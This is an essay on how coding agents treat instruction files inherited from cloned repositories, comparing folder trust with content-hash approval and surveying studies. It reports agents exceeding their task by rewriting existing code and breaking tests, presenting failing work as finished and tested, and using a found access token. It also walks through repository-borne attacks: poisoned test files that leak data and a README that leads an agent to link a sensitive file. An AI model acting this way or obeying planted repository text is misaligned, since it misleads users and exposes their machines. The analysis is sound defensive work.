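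Anthropic has taken a similar position in two other disputes. According to *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, Anthropic holds that a user who accepts the trust dialog consents to the full project configuration. In July, Anthropic told the security firm Wiz that a different flaw was "outside our threat model" because the developer had chosen to trust the folder and had then approved the edit, according to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026). These accounts make Mindgard's paraphrase more believable. But both disputes were about files already in the folder when the user trusted it, so neither shows why that trust should extend to files that arrive later.

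There is a good argument that folder trust should persist after a pull or merge changes the files. A user who pulls a library will usually run its new code soon afterwards, if only by running the tests. A hostile contributor could hide an attack in that code, and a prompt about changed settings wouldn't stop it. Anyone who updates software without reading every line is trusting its contributors and their review process. On this view, ending folder trust after every change wouldn't reflect the trust the user already places in them.

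Mindgard answers that users see nothing in the dialog about approving every future commit. The people who can commit also change over time, so an approval given in January also covers commits from a contractor who joins in July or a thief with a stolen access token. Mindgard calls the appeal to user responsibility backwards, since tools have a trust system precisely because people can't audit every configuration file on every pull.

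These replies are stronger security arguments about launch commands than about the rest of a repository. The user expects new code to run when she runs the tests, but she has less reason to expect a new program to start when she opens her agent. The point about the dialog matters most for adoption. The programmer's yes in April can't show what she thinks of a rule the maintainer wrote in July. At most it could show that she was willing to accept whatever he wrote later, but she was asked only whether she trusted the project. The same problem affects a user who did read AGENTS.md in April, because the pull changed the file after she read it. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a warning about sources that have changed since the user last checked them.

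Some of Mindgard's account may be out of date. It lists `notify`, `model_provider` and `model_providers` among the Codex settings that a project's file can influence. According to a May 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex ignores all three in a project's file and prints a warning when it finds them.

### Approving a folder and approving a text

The alternative is content approval, which is tied to the exact text of a file and lapses when the text changes. A long-standing example is direnv, a program that runs a project's `.envrc` script when the user enters the folder in a terminal, usually to set environment variables. It blocks a new `.envrc` until she types `direnv allow`, then stores a hash (a short fingerprint of the file's location and contents) and checks it on later visits. If a pull changes even one character, the hash no longer matches and direnv blocks the file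 until she approves it again. If she edits the file through direnv's edit command, direnv approves the changes automatically.

Until 2025, the code editor Cursor tied a user's approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so a changed command under the same name needed no new approval. The security company Check Point published this as a vulnerability in August 2025. According to Mindgard, Cursor released a fix thirteen days after disclosure, without arguing about threat models or user fatigue, and users now have to approve a changed server again. VS Code also requires users to confirm that they trust an MCP server when they add it or change its configuration, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by Mindgard.

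OpenAI also uses content approval for Codex's own hooks, which are commands that run at set moments, such as the start of a session. By May 2026, OpenAI's documentation said that Codex records trust "against the hook's current hash" and skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it.

| What the user approves | What the approval is tied to | After a pull changes the content |
|---|---|---|
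| A folder in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI | The folder | The approval stands |
| An MCP server in Cursor, before the 2025 fix | The server's name | The approval stood |
| An MCP server in Cursor, after the fix | The server's configuration | Cursor asks again |
| An `.envrc` file in direnv | The file's location and exact text | direnv blocks the file |
| A command hook in Codex | The hook's exact definition | Codex skips the hook |

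OpenAI's hook review makes its reply to Mindgard harder to defend as a general rule. If a second question is bearable for a changed hook, it should be bearable for a changed MCP server, which also starts a program. But Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) found that Codex still launched a trusted project's MCP servers without the second review, and that Claude Code had no such review even for hooks. (Datadog sells monitoring software and is developing a product that guards coding agents.)

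Content approval also covers only what is hashed. Datadog Security Labs points out that Codex hashes a hook's definition but not any script it names, so someone could change the script and keep the approval. direnv has a similar gap when one `.envrc` loads another. A tool that hashed CLAUDE.md would also have to hash every file CLAUDE.md imports, or the maintainer could change the agent's instructions without changing the approved file.

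All the content approvals in the table apply to things that run. Mindgard lists CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md among the files that stale trust lets through, but it proposes hashing only the settings files and whatever they refer to, such as hook scripts and command definitions. One reason to treat instruction files separately is that a changed launch command takes effect before the model reads anything, while a changed rule works only if the model follows it and the resulting actions pass any approval prompts the tool shows.

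That protection is incomplete, as a flaw Wiz reported in July showed. A repository's README told the agent to add a line to a harmless-looking settings file, which was a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. According to The Hacker News, Claude Code's approval prompt in Wiz's test named only the settings file, although current versions warn about such links. Plain text in a repository can therefore lead an agent to do serious damage even when the user approves each step.

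For security, then, settings that launch programs need the stricter check, because they can take effect without the model's cooperation. The question of whose instructions the agent follows is mostly about the text. A changed launch command shouldn't run unseen, whether or not the programmer has adopted it. A new rule about crediting the AI is harmless to her machine, so the only question is whether she endorses it.

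### How many prompts a user would see

Mindgard responds to the worry that frequent prompts would tire users by arguing that settings for MCP servers and hooks rarely change. Most users would see no prompt in an ordinary week, and would see one when somebody else had changed those settings. Mindgard gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because a project has little reason to keep changing how it launches its tools.

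Instruction files often change after they are created. Zarzycki reports that 81.8% of instruction sets had changed since their creation, and that 106,279 commits touched agent files. That is an average of about 18 commits for each of the 5,942 sets with a file history. The total apparently includes the commits that created the files, and without them the average is about 16.

The files are also young. Zarzycki reports how many projects adopted their first surviving file in each of four periods since January 2025. If adoption was spread evenly within each period, the average set was about seven months old at the census, so sixteen later commits work out to a little more than two a month.

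Suppose the programmer works with twenty such repositories, pulls each one every morning, and uses a tool that prompts her again whenever an instruction file has changed. The twenty projects would make about 48 changes a month, so she would see at most 48 prompts, or roughly two per working day. If she pulled each repository once a month, she would see at most twenty, because one prompt can cover everything that has changed since the last prompt. If she cloned a library, fixed a bug and never pulled again, she would see none.

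Two prompts a day is far fewer than the warnings that led Microsoft to invent workspace trust, but many of them would be about a corrected typo or a renamed command. After a month she might well approve them without reading them. OpenAI's worry about fatigue is therefore more convincing for instruction text than for the launch settings that Mindgard's report was mainly about.

The average could easily mislead, however, because a few very busy projects can produce most of the commits. If five of a hundred instruction sets had 300 commits each and the other 95 had about three each, the average would still be about 18. Most users would then rarely see a prompt, while people working on the five busiest projects would see one almost every day. Zarzycki gives no median or measure of spread. There is at least some skew, because 18.2% of the sets never changed, which leaves an average of nearly 22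 commits for each of the others. Zarzycki also cites an earlier study, by Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, in which half of the AGENTS.md files had never changed.

A tool could reduce the number of prompts by not asking about the user's own edits, as direnv does. The owner of a solo project would then see almost no prompts. The tool would still need a policy for edits by her agent, though. Of the commits that Zarzycki counted, 24.5% carry an AI agent's mark, and it would be strange to let an agent change its own instructions without a prompt. The prompts could also be quicker to read if the tool showed what changed and who committed it, as Mindgard proposes. Reading one altered line takes a few seconds, compared with about four minutes for a whole instruction set of median length.

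### Code review as a safeguard

Code review, the safeguard Anthropic pointed to, could make these prompts unnecessary if reviewers reliably checked changes to instruction files before anyone pulled them. Mindgard doubts that review is enough even for settings, because a reviewer could miss one changed word in a forty-file pull request, or not know that the word decides which program starts.

The November 2026 study by Yang and colleagues provides the best evidence on this for instruction files. They drew their 2,870 pull requests from about 460,000 commits that touched such files in an archive of public code, keeping only pull requests whose full discussion they could recover. Two of the researchers sorted the comments by hand, without seeing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They counted a comment as substantive if it raised at least one concern about the instructions, and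 agreed closely on which comments did.

In 721 of the pull requests, no human or AI reviewer left a usable comment on any part of the change. Setting aside those and the 949 whose reviewers discussed only the other files leaves 1,200 in which somebody commented on the instruction file. In 408 of these, the comments raised no concern and consisted of things like a bare approval or a summary of the change. AI reviewers were especially prone to summaries, which made up 39.5% of their comments on instruction files. That leaves the 792, or 27.6%, with a substantive comment. (The paper puts the share without one at 71.9%, but its own counts give 72.4%.)

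The 27.6% includes reviews that no person took part in. Of the 792 pull requests, 194 were reviewed only by AI systems and three only by other automated tools. So at most 595 of the 2,870 changes, about one in five, had both a human reviewer and a discussion that raised any concern about the instructions.

People who review these changes closely do find important problems. A reviewer at langfuse-python noticed that a proposed permission would let Claude print any file, including one that holds secrets, and send the contents to the model. Contributors acted on most of the reviewers' concerns whose outcome the researchers could trace. Mindgard's forty-file pull request is an unusually hard case, since most changes that include instruction files are far smaller.

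The study provides less evidence about later edits than about new files, because 72.4% of the changed instruction files were new. A reviewer might be more likely to catch a problem in a later edit, where she can compare two versions, or might skip the edit because it's a single line. Some of the reviewers who didn't comment probably read the file, but Anthropic's argument depends on reviewers reliably catching bad changes, and these numbers give little reason to expect that.

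#### Whether someone who only pulls has reviewed anything

Within one team, code review could still do what Anthropic wants it to do. A developer may pull her colleagues' change to AGENTS.md without reading it, but people whose job includes deciding such things had the chance to read it. The rule is her employer's, and it can apply to her work whether or not she has read it. If the review was careless, the team can fix its review process.

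The programmer who pulls from the date library has no part in its review process. The people who approve changes there ask whether a rule suits the library and have no reason to ask whether it suits her employer. Even if they discuss the ban on mentioning AI tools for a week and approve it unanimously, that shows only that the library's maintainers want the rule, and she still hasn't heard of it. Better review upstream would protect her from mistakes and attacks, but the maintainers can't adopt a rule on her behalf.

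She only types `git pull`, and the new text is in her folder before she can read it. If she has commits of her own, such as the leap-year fix, Git may also create a merge commit with her name on it. That commit records only that she combined two histories, although it changes AGENTS.md compared with her previous version, which would usually suggest that she had made a decision about the file. The maintainer is still listed in the history as the author of the new line. Pulling doesn't require her to review the change, and an agent reading the history can't tell whether she did.

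Asking her agent to check the update is a poor substitute. The agent would normally load the new AGENTS.md before starting the review, and Yang and colleagues report that in several of their tests the reviewing agent followed the rules it was supposed to assess. An instruction not to comment on changes to AGENTS.md could therefore influence the review meant to catch it.

The hardest case is a user who did adopt the file properly. Suppose the programmer read all three lines in April and told her agent, "Follow AGENTS.md in this project." In July she pulls the version that bans any mention of AI tools in commits and pull requests. Her instruction could mean only the three rules she had read, in which case she hasn't adopted the new one. It could also mean that the agent should follow the project's rules as they change, much as an employee told to follow the house style doesn't ask again after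 every revision.

The second reading seems more natural for the test command, since she probably wouldn't want the agent to keep using one that no longer exists. It's less natural for a rule that limits what she tells other people about her work. An agent could follow the new test command and ask her about the ban if it detected that the line had changed since April. To detect that, it would need a record of the version she had read, which folder trust doesn't provide.

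## What agents do with instructions their user did not write

If the programmer never opens AGENTS.md, her agent has to decide what to do with the maintainer's rules. In experiments with instruction files, agents have mostly followed them. The researchers varied the files, tasks and models, but none tested whether an agent treats a stranger's file differently from its user's own.

### Whether agents follow the file

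*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of ordinary use. It tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent worked on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had committed an instruction file. It attempted each task once with no file, once with a model-generated file, and once with the developers' own. Each agent also attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set drawn from popular projects, once with no file and once with a generated one, bringing the total to about 4,050 runs.

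The agents followed the files' advice about tools. When a file mentioned uv, a package manager for Python, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Projects that mention uv are also more likely to be set up for it, so this comparison may overstate the file's influence. But the agents also ran more tests and used more project-specific tools when a file was present than when the researchers had removed it.

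Following the files didn't make the agents much better or worse at the tasks. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated ones lowered it by 2% on the same tasks, and either difference could easily be chance. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that the files "tend to reduce task success", but the study's current text doesn't support that. The files had a clearer effect on cost, which rose by 20% to 23% with the generated files and by about 19% with the developers' files. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a study of Codex on 26 repositories, apparently found efficiency gains instead, according to a summary in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026).

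Compliance looks lower outside the laboratory. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 6,541 commits by agents in 268 public repositories, using scripts to test whether the commits obeyed the 2,053 project instructions that could be checked this way. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed some instructions every time and others never, so few were near the average. Some of the instructions they always followed may describe things agents do anyway. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which agents complied with individual policies about 80% to 86% of the time.

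Someone who has cloned a library can't tell which of the maintainer's rules her agent will follow, even if she knows that agents follow most rules.

### When the file contradicts the code

A maintainer may change the code and forget to update AGENTS.md. To find out what agents do then, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects for *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026). In each project, the instruction file specified one set of conventions and the existing code consistently used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for messages where every module used a logging library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature that required four or five such choices. Each agent did every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file and twice without it, for 320 runs in all.

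Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. Codex mentioned a conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, although the request was for one new feature. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. Under OpenAI's rules, models should keep side effects under control.

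An outdated rule is more dangerous in a clone than in the maintainer's own copy. If the date library's AGENTS.md still named a time-zone package that the maintainer had replaced last year, he would probably recognize the mistake in the agent's work. The programmer has read neither the file nor most of the code, so she might accept the mistake. Xu and Wu found an outdated rule even in the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where for 24 days an AGENTS.md included an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

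The extra sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code whenever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement. With this instruction, the agent followed the code in 91.4% of choices. Codex stopped rewriting old modules, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

Xu and Wu attribute both results to the ranking of user messages above tool output, since the file arrives in a user message and the code arrives as tool output. The results fit this explanation, but Xu and Wu didn't test it by delivering the same file as tool output. A written rule may also prevail because it is an explicit instruction, while code is only an example of what somebody once did.

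*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 5,625 trials with two Claude and two GPT models, provides some evidence for this second explanation. When the request told the agents to keep to the existing code's conventions, without naming any, they copied its pattern in 359 of 360 trials, even though it went against their usual preference. The researchers then put guidance against the existing pattern in the task description. A written rule that claimed priority over the code produced working code with the new pattern in 59 of 60 trials, but a code example alone did so in only 38. Both were in the task description, so the channel can't explain the difference. In four open-source repositories, a rule in the instruction file also raised the number of runs that produced working code with the new pattern from 0 to 117 out of 120.

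The researchers treat such a rule as the intent behind the new task, which is reasonable in their experiment because they wrote both. In a cloned library, a maintainer's rule would be in the same file and could be just as effective.

Claude Code introduces the programmer's personal file and the stranger's under one heading, which does little to separate them. Xu and Wu quote the heading as "Codebase and user instructions are shown below", followed by an order to follow the instructions exactly. The order doesn't seem to be necessary, since Codex adds nothing like it and followed the outdated file slightly more often than Claude Code did.

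The one-sentence fix is still encouraging for users. OpenAI's documentation ranks a project's file above the personal one, yet a sentence in the personal file limited what the project's file could do by telling the agent how much weight to give a source. The agents hadn't worked out the file's standing for themselves, but they could act on a user's statement about it.

### When the file contradicts the task

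An instruction file can also conflict with the user's request. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave the same 278-word rules file to Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Each agent worked on up to 20 small repositories, each with a three-step task and hidden tests. The agents attempted each task once with no file, once with the rules file, and once with a neutral file of about the same length. Gemini CLI missed some runs when Dhuri's credit ran out.

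Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a file, 100% with the neutral file, and 67.7% with the rules file. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex's pass rate fell because two of the rules conflicted, which Dhuri hadn't planned. One required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. The other required any operation a caller might retry, such as a payment, to demand a special key from the caller, so that a repeated request doesn't take effect twice. Codex added the key requirement even where the task hadn't asked for it. The hidden tests never sent a key, so tests of those operations failed.

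Codex's reading was defensible, because the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The hidden tests follow Dhuri's view that the task should take priority, so the lower score partly reflects that view. Still, a user who asked for a simple booking page wouldn't expect it to reject ordinary requests because of a rule she had never read.

She might also have trouble finding out. In 11 of the 36 steps that Codex completed under the rules file, it presented the work as finished and tested in its final message, although the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Codex had written its own tests, and those passed. In three of the 11 messages, it attributed the extra requirement to the repository's rules, which would at least have told her where to look. The 11 steps came from only four repositories, and an early mistake carried over into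 later steps, so they don't show how often this would happen.

Dhuri also tested whether a rules file stops agents from taking forbidden actions, such as using a route marked off limits. Three of the agents worked with their permission prompts off, behind a filter that blocked forbidden requests. They attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 steps without the rules file and in 2 of 45 with it, and OpenCode made all of these attempts. These numbers are too small to show a difference. An error in the run script also left most of these results without unfiltered runs for comparison.

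Obeying a careful stranger's file might sometimes protect a user who hasn't read it, though the evidence is weak, with only five runs in each condition. Without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five relevant runs. When the file included a rule against using credentials it hadn't been given, no such token reached the service in five runs, although the filter had to block one attempt.

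Agents are much less likely to follow a rule when doing so would mean giving up the task. Yang, He and Zhou tested this in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), using 106 issues from 49 open-source projects with rules about AI contributions. They ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and with GPT-5.5, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent completed 280 runs.

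In projects that ban AI contributions, no agent refused to contribute on its own. When the researchers quoted the ban in AGENTS.md, Codex with GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs, and the other three agents still never refused. Quoting a rule that required disclosure of AI help was more effective. Disclosure rates rose from 37% to 77% for Claude Code and from 40% to 76% for Codex with GPT-5.5, but stayed at about 20% for OpenCode.

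An agent can disclose its help and still finish the job, but to obey a ban it has to refuse the user. Putting the user's request ahead of the ban seems right for a private copy, but less clearly right for a pull request. The best response might be to write the fix and warn the user not to submit it. The study would apparently have counted that as a violation, since only a stated refusal complied with a ban. So the zero compliance scores don't show that the agents did anything their users would have objected to.

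The disclosure rule is the closest rule in these studies to the date library's credit rule, but it requires the opposite. None of the studies tested a rule that tells an agent to leave its name out.

Where a maintainer puts a rule also affects whether an agent sees it. Agents opened the file containing a rule in 12 of 347 runs when that file didn't load automatically. A maintainer can therefore change what a stranger's agent does by moving a sentence from the contribution guide to AGENTS.md, without changing the project's policy.

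### Instructions in other repository files

A README or source file reaches the model as tool output, and only when the agent opens it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how well models resist instructions in tool output that conflict with what the user wants. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflict scenarios, five times each. In the coding scenarios that used a simulated agent, the conflicting instruction was in a repository's README.

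On average, models kept to the user's requirements in 69.6% of the tool-output scenarios. They did better, at 84.6%, when a user's message conflicted with the system prompt. Scores on tool output varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 100%, GPT-5.4 at 97.2% and Qwen 3 235B at 5.4%. All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, but they describe the scoring in detail.

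Where an instruction appears probably matters a great deal. In one experiment, the best models almost never obeyed a README against the user's wishes, while in another, agents followed an outdated AGENTS.md in nine choices out of ten. The experiments used different models and different kinds of instruction, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to location.

The type of instruction also mattered. Models resisted attempts to extract information 80.3% of the time, but kept to the requested answer format only 49.8% of the time. When text in the tool output told them to append something to the answer, they resisted 46.2% of the time. A rule about how a commit message should end is more like an instruction to append text than an attempt to extract data. Models may be better at recognizing dangerous instructions than unauthorized ones. If so, harmless rules like the credit rule are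 the most likely to be followed.

The effect of repository material also depends on the user's request. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted data-leaking code in the build and test files of 20 real projects. They tested Codex with GPT-5.4, varying the task, the wording of the request, and the rules the user supplied. In the main experiment's 1,920 runs, the agent could act without asking for approval.

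| What the user asked for | Runs in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The highest rate is about 5.3 times the lowest, although the paper reports a 4.5-fold difference. The tasks rank in this order because an agent that the user tells to run the tests treats test files as something to execute, while an agent fixing a bug reads and runs fewer of them. In a closer comparison of two tasks, agents warned the user in 8.2% of runs where the task was to run tests and 30.9% of runs where it was to install software, though they had opened the poisoned file in most runs of both.

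Very short, vague requests led to fewer successful attacks, apparently because the agent did less work. Security rules from the user produced more warnings but didn't reliably prevent the attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

These attacks show that a repository's influence depends on what the agent is asked to do. A programmer who asks an agent to run the tests in effect lets the test files control what happens next, whether or not she meant to trust them that far. Because the attacks worked when the agent ran code, they don't show that it would have obeyed written rules from the same attacker.

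### What the experiments left out

In each study, the relation between the user and the repository stayed the same:

| Study | Runs | What the researchers changed | Whose repository it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | About 4,050 | Whether there was a file and whether a model wrote it | Public projects |
| Xu and Wu | 320 | One sentence in the user's personal file | Projects built for the test |
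| Zhu, Xu and colleagues | 5,625 | The existing code and the guidance | One built for the test, four public |
| Dhuri | 348 valid task sequences and boundary runs | No file, a rules file or a neutral file | Projects built for the test |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,120 | How a contribution rule reached the agent | Public projects |
| Zhu, Zhao and colleagues | 1,920 | The task, its wording and the user's rules | Public projects with poisoned files |
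| McCauley and colleagues | Five per scenario and model | The conflict, its wording and its source | Simulated |

None of these studies compared the user's own repository with someone else's, or a user who had read the file with one who hadn't. Gloaguen and colleagues came closest by comparing files written by developers with files generated by models, but neither kind came from the user. For the tasks with developers' files, they also removed the Git history and the recorded address of the original project so that agents couldn't look up the real solution, which left agents without the best clues to ownership.

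The results therefore measure how closely agents follow instruction files, but can't show whether agents use judgment about which files their user has adopted. An agent that follows 90% of a file's choices would behave the same whether it assumed that every instruction file was its user's or never considered the question.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, can already move the same rule between the system prompt, a tool description, CLAUDE.md and a user message. A researcher could instead keep the rule in one place and change the owner. In one version, the Git records would show that the user had written the date library's AGENTS.md. In another, a stranger would have written it and the user wouldn't mention it. The third would use the stranger's file again, but the user would say she had read it and agreed. An agent with good judgment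 would use the test command in all three. It would follow the credit rule without comment in the first and third, and tell her about the rule in the second. If the agent behaved the same way in all three, that would show that ownership and reading made no difference to its behavior.

### Why obedience helps in one repository and harms in another

A user wants her agent to obey the instruction file in her own project. If she writes "never edit the billing code" and the agent ignores the line, it has failed her. But if the agent is just as obedient in a stranger's repository, it carries out the stranger's wishes under her name. This problem is easy to miss because most of those wishes also serve her.

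Suppose a cloned AGENTS.md has twenty rules, of which seventeen help the programmer and three don't suit her. An agent that follows 90% of rules, regardless of content, will follow about fifteen of the useful ones and nearly three of the others. Making the agent less obedient overall is a poor solution. At 50%, it would follow about one fewer unwanted rule but about seven fewer useful ones, and it would also ignore half the rules she wrote herself. She would do better with an agent that still followed 90% of her own rules but was more selective about a stranger's.

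Compliance benchmarks don't reward that kind of selectiveness. If an agent in a cloned repository adds a credit line that AGENTS.md forbids because its user would want one, it will fail a test that checks only whether it followed the file. Training a model to score well on such tests could make it more useful to people who write their own files, but also more compliant with instructions written by strangers.

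## How to accept, change or refuse an inherited file

Agents follow most of the rules they load, so the user has to choose which rules to keep. This is easiest after cloning and before the first session, when the agent has not yet loaded the files.

### List the files and read them

In the date library, the programmer can search for every common format at once:

```
$ git ls-files '*AGENTS*.md' '*CLAUDE*.md' '*GEMINI*.md' '*.cursorrules' \
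    '*.claude/*' '*.cursor/*' '*.codex/*' '.github/*instructions*'
.claude/rules/releases.md
AGENTS.md
CLAUDE.md
packages/parser/AGENTS.md
```

This finds a file that the shorter search after the clone missed because the file is in a hidden folder. Anthropic writes that Claude Code loads the Markdown files in `.claude/rules/` at launch, with the same priority as `.claude/CLAUDE.md`, unless a file's header limits it to certain paths. Searching for one name is often not enough, since 42.2% of the popular repositories with instruction files that Shanto and colleagues examined keep more than one format.

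She should read the files in a text editor, because GitHub's formatted view hides HTML comments, which the model sees if it opens the file itself. She also has to open any files they import. She can skim the build notes, but she should read slowly any line that would make the agent send something off her machine, or that affects what other people learn about her work, such as the credit rule. For example, `releases.md` might contain only the line "After each bug fix, push a new release tag."

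Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command checks for contradictions between instruction files and for references to files or commands that don't exist. It helps with outdated rules, but it runs inside a session and can't identify which rules the user would reject.

During a session, `/context all` lists the instruction files that loaded at launch. According to Anthropic, `/context` also shows the skills and subagents in use. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder doesn't appear in the launch list, but Claude Code prints a line with the file's path when it loads the file.

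### Keep, edit, replace or leave unloaded

| Choice | What the user does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Tells the agent that she has read the file and accepts it | She has to look again after each pull |
| Edit | Changes the lines she dislikes and commits the result | Later merges may conflict, and the edit can slip into a pull request |
| Replace | Writes her own file | She has to work out the build commands herself and notice when they change |
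| Leave unloaded | Excludes the file in her tool's settings | The agent starts without the project's commands and warnings |

To keep a file, she can write a short note in her private instructions for the project:

```
I have read AGENTS.md, version 4be1c07. Follow it, but credit
yourself in every commit. If the version differs, show me what changed.
```

The version is the first few characters of the hash that `git hash-object AGENTS.md` prints. Git computes the hash from the file's text, so it changes whenever the text does, and the agent can run the same command to compare. This is adoption by statement with a manual form of content approval, which depends on the agent making the comparison.

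If she edits the file and also plans to send the maintainer her leap-year fix, she should commit the edit on a separate branch. Otherwise her pull request will include her changes to his rules. In Codex she can override the file without editing it by adding an AGENTS.override.md in the same directory, which Codex reads instead of AGENTS.md. If she lists the new file in `.git/info/exclude`, Git will leave it out of her commits.

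To leave the files unloaded in Claude Code, she can add this setting to `.claude/settings.local.json`, which stays on her machine:

```
{ "claudeMdExcludes": [
    "**/dateparse/**/AGENTS.md",
    "**/dateparse/**/CLAUDE.md",
    "**/dateparse/.claude/rules/**" ] }
```

By doing this, she loses project knowledge as well as rules. Zarzycki found such knowledge in 86.2% of instruction sets. If the library's AGENTS.md warns that plain `pytest` skips the leap-year tests, an agent that never sees the warning could report that all tests pass when the fix is wrong. The average loss may be small, since the developers' files made no clear difference to success in the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, but it could be larger in a library like this one, where the usual test command skips relevant tests. She can recover part of the loss by leaving the file unloaded and adding "look up the test command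 in AGENTS.md" to her request, so that the agent opens the file to find that one fact.

### Keeping a fork's version through later merges

Gridpress, the company product that began as a fork of `tablekit`, needs its corrected pull-request line to survive later merges. The company can tell Git to keep its own version of the whole file, with a recipe adapted here from Git's documentation:

```
$ echo 'AGENTS.md merge=ours' >> .gitattributes
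$ git config merge.ours.driver true
```

The first command assigns a merge program called `ours` to every AGENTS.md in the repository. The second defines that program as `true`, a standard command that does nothing and reports success. Git gives the program the fork's version and keeps the result, so the fork's text stays unchanged. Cloning the project copies `.gitattributes` once it's committed, but not the merge program's definition, so each developer who merges has to run the second command.

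The rule works only when both sides have changed the file since their last common version, because Git doesn't run the merge program otherwise. If upstream has changed the file and the fork hasn't, Git takes upstream's version without calling the program, as Hamano (2024) explains in *a merge strategy that makes any file difference a merge conflict*, a message to Git's mailing list. Hamano maintains Git, so this is the intended behavior. The rule therefore doesn't protect an inherited AGENTS.md that nobody at Gridpress has edited.

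Committing a small edit to the fork's copy fixes this, even if the edit only adds a line such as "Gridpress maintains its own copy of this file". The fork's text will then differ from upstream's after every merge, so the next upstream change will again count as a change on both sides. The rule fails when a developer pulls with `--rebase`, because replaying her commits on top of upstream's swaps the two sides and Git keeps upstream's text.

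With `merge=ours`, a fork also misses upstream's corrections, such as a new test command, and Git reports no conflict to alert anyone. The line `AGENTS.md -merge` in `.gitattributes` seems better for instruction files. According to Git's manual, Git then provisionally keeps the current branch's version and declares a conflict, so a person has to decide. This line needs no second command, but it has the same limit as `merge=ours`.

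Neither line helps if the fork deleted the file, because there is no version to keep. Somebody has to confirm the deletion with `git rm AGENTS.md` whenever a merge brings in upstream changes to the file. Replacing the file with a one-line version is less trouble than deleting it.

Anyone can look at upstream's changes before merging them. In the programmer's clone of the date library, the commands are:

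```
$ git fetch origin
$ git diff HEAD...origin/main -- '*AGENTS*.md' '*CLAUDE*.md' '*.claude/*'
-Do not credit the AI in commit messages.
+Do not mention AI tools in commits or pull requests.
```

The output here is shortened. Fetching downloads the new commits without changing the files in her folder. The three dots limit the comparison to changes since the common ancestor, which leaves out her own edits, and the patterns limit it to instruction files, including new ones. If she accepts the changes, she should run `git merge origin/main` rather than `git pull`, which would fetch again and could bring in commits she hasn't seen. In a fork, the original repository is usually called `upstream` instead of `origin`.

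### What an agent can do when the user has said nothing

Most users won't do any of this for a quick bug fix, so the agent needs a reasonable way to act without instructions about the file. It can learn something from Git first. `git log -- AGENTS.md` shows who changed the file, and `git remote -v` shows where the copy came from. If the user's name never appears in the file's history, she probably didn't write it. (In her employer's repository the names will be her colleagues', and their rules may well apply to her.)

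Suppose the programmer types only "Fix the leap-year bug and commit the fix." The agent first tells her, "This library has instruction files written by its maintainers, and I'll use them for testing and commit format." It fixes the bug, writes the regression test, runs `make test-all` and commits. Pushing the release tag required by `releases.md` would affect other people and goes beyond her request, so the agent asks, "The library's rules call for pushing a release tag after each fix. Should I do that?" She answers, "No, this copy is only for us." The agent then reports, "The bug is fixed and the tests pass. I followed AGENTS.md for the test command, the regression test and the commit format. I kept my co-author line, although AGENTS.md has a rule against it. I can remove it if you like."

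The agent interrupted her once. It didn't ask about the credit line, because she can amend a local commit in seconds. If her personal instructions had required the line, the agent would have known she wanted it and should have asked before dropping it. If she had said the fix was for the maintainer, the agent could reasonably have followed his rule and told her so.

The agent also shouldn't repeat the introduction every session. Claude Code can already save notes between sessions, including approaches the user has confirmed, and it stores them separately for each repository. If an agent saved her answer with the file's version, it would need to ask again only when the text changed.

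If the same request runs overnight in an automated pipeline, nobody is there to answer the question about the tag. The agent should not push the tag, and should say so in its report: "I did not push a release tag, which the library's rules call for after each fix. You can push one if you want a release." If it can't finish the job without a step that needs someone's approval, it should save its work and stop. Whoever sets up the pipeline can also decide beforehand which instruction files to accept, by recording the approved version of each and having the job stop if a file differs. A pipeline that checks pull requests from strangers should take these files from the main branch, since a pull request can change AGENTS.md as well as the code.

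Today's agents don't all behave this way, but a user can request it in her personal instruction file:

```
In repositories I didn't write, tell me once which instruction files
you are using. Ask before you publish, push or contact anyone because
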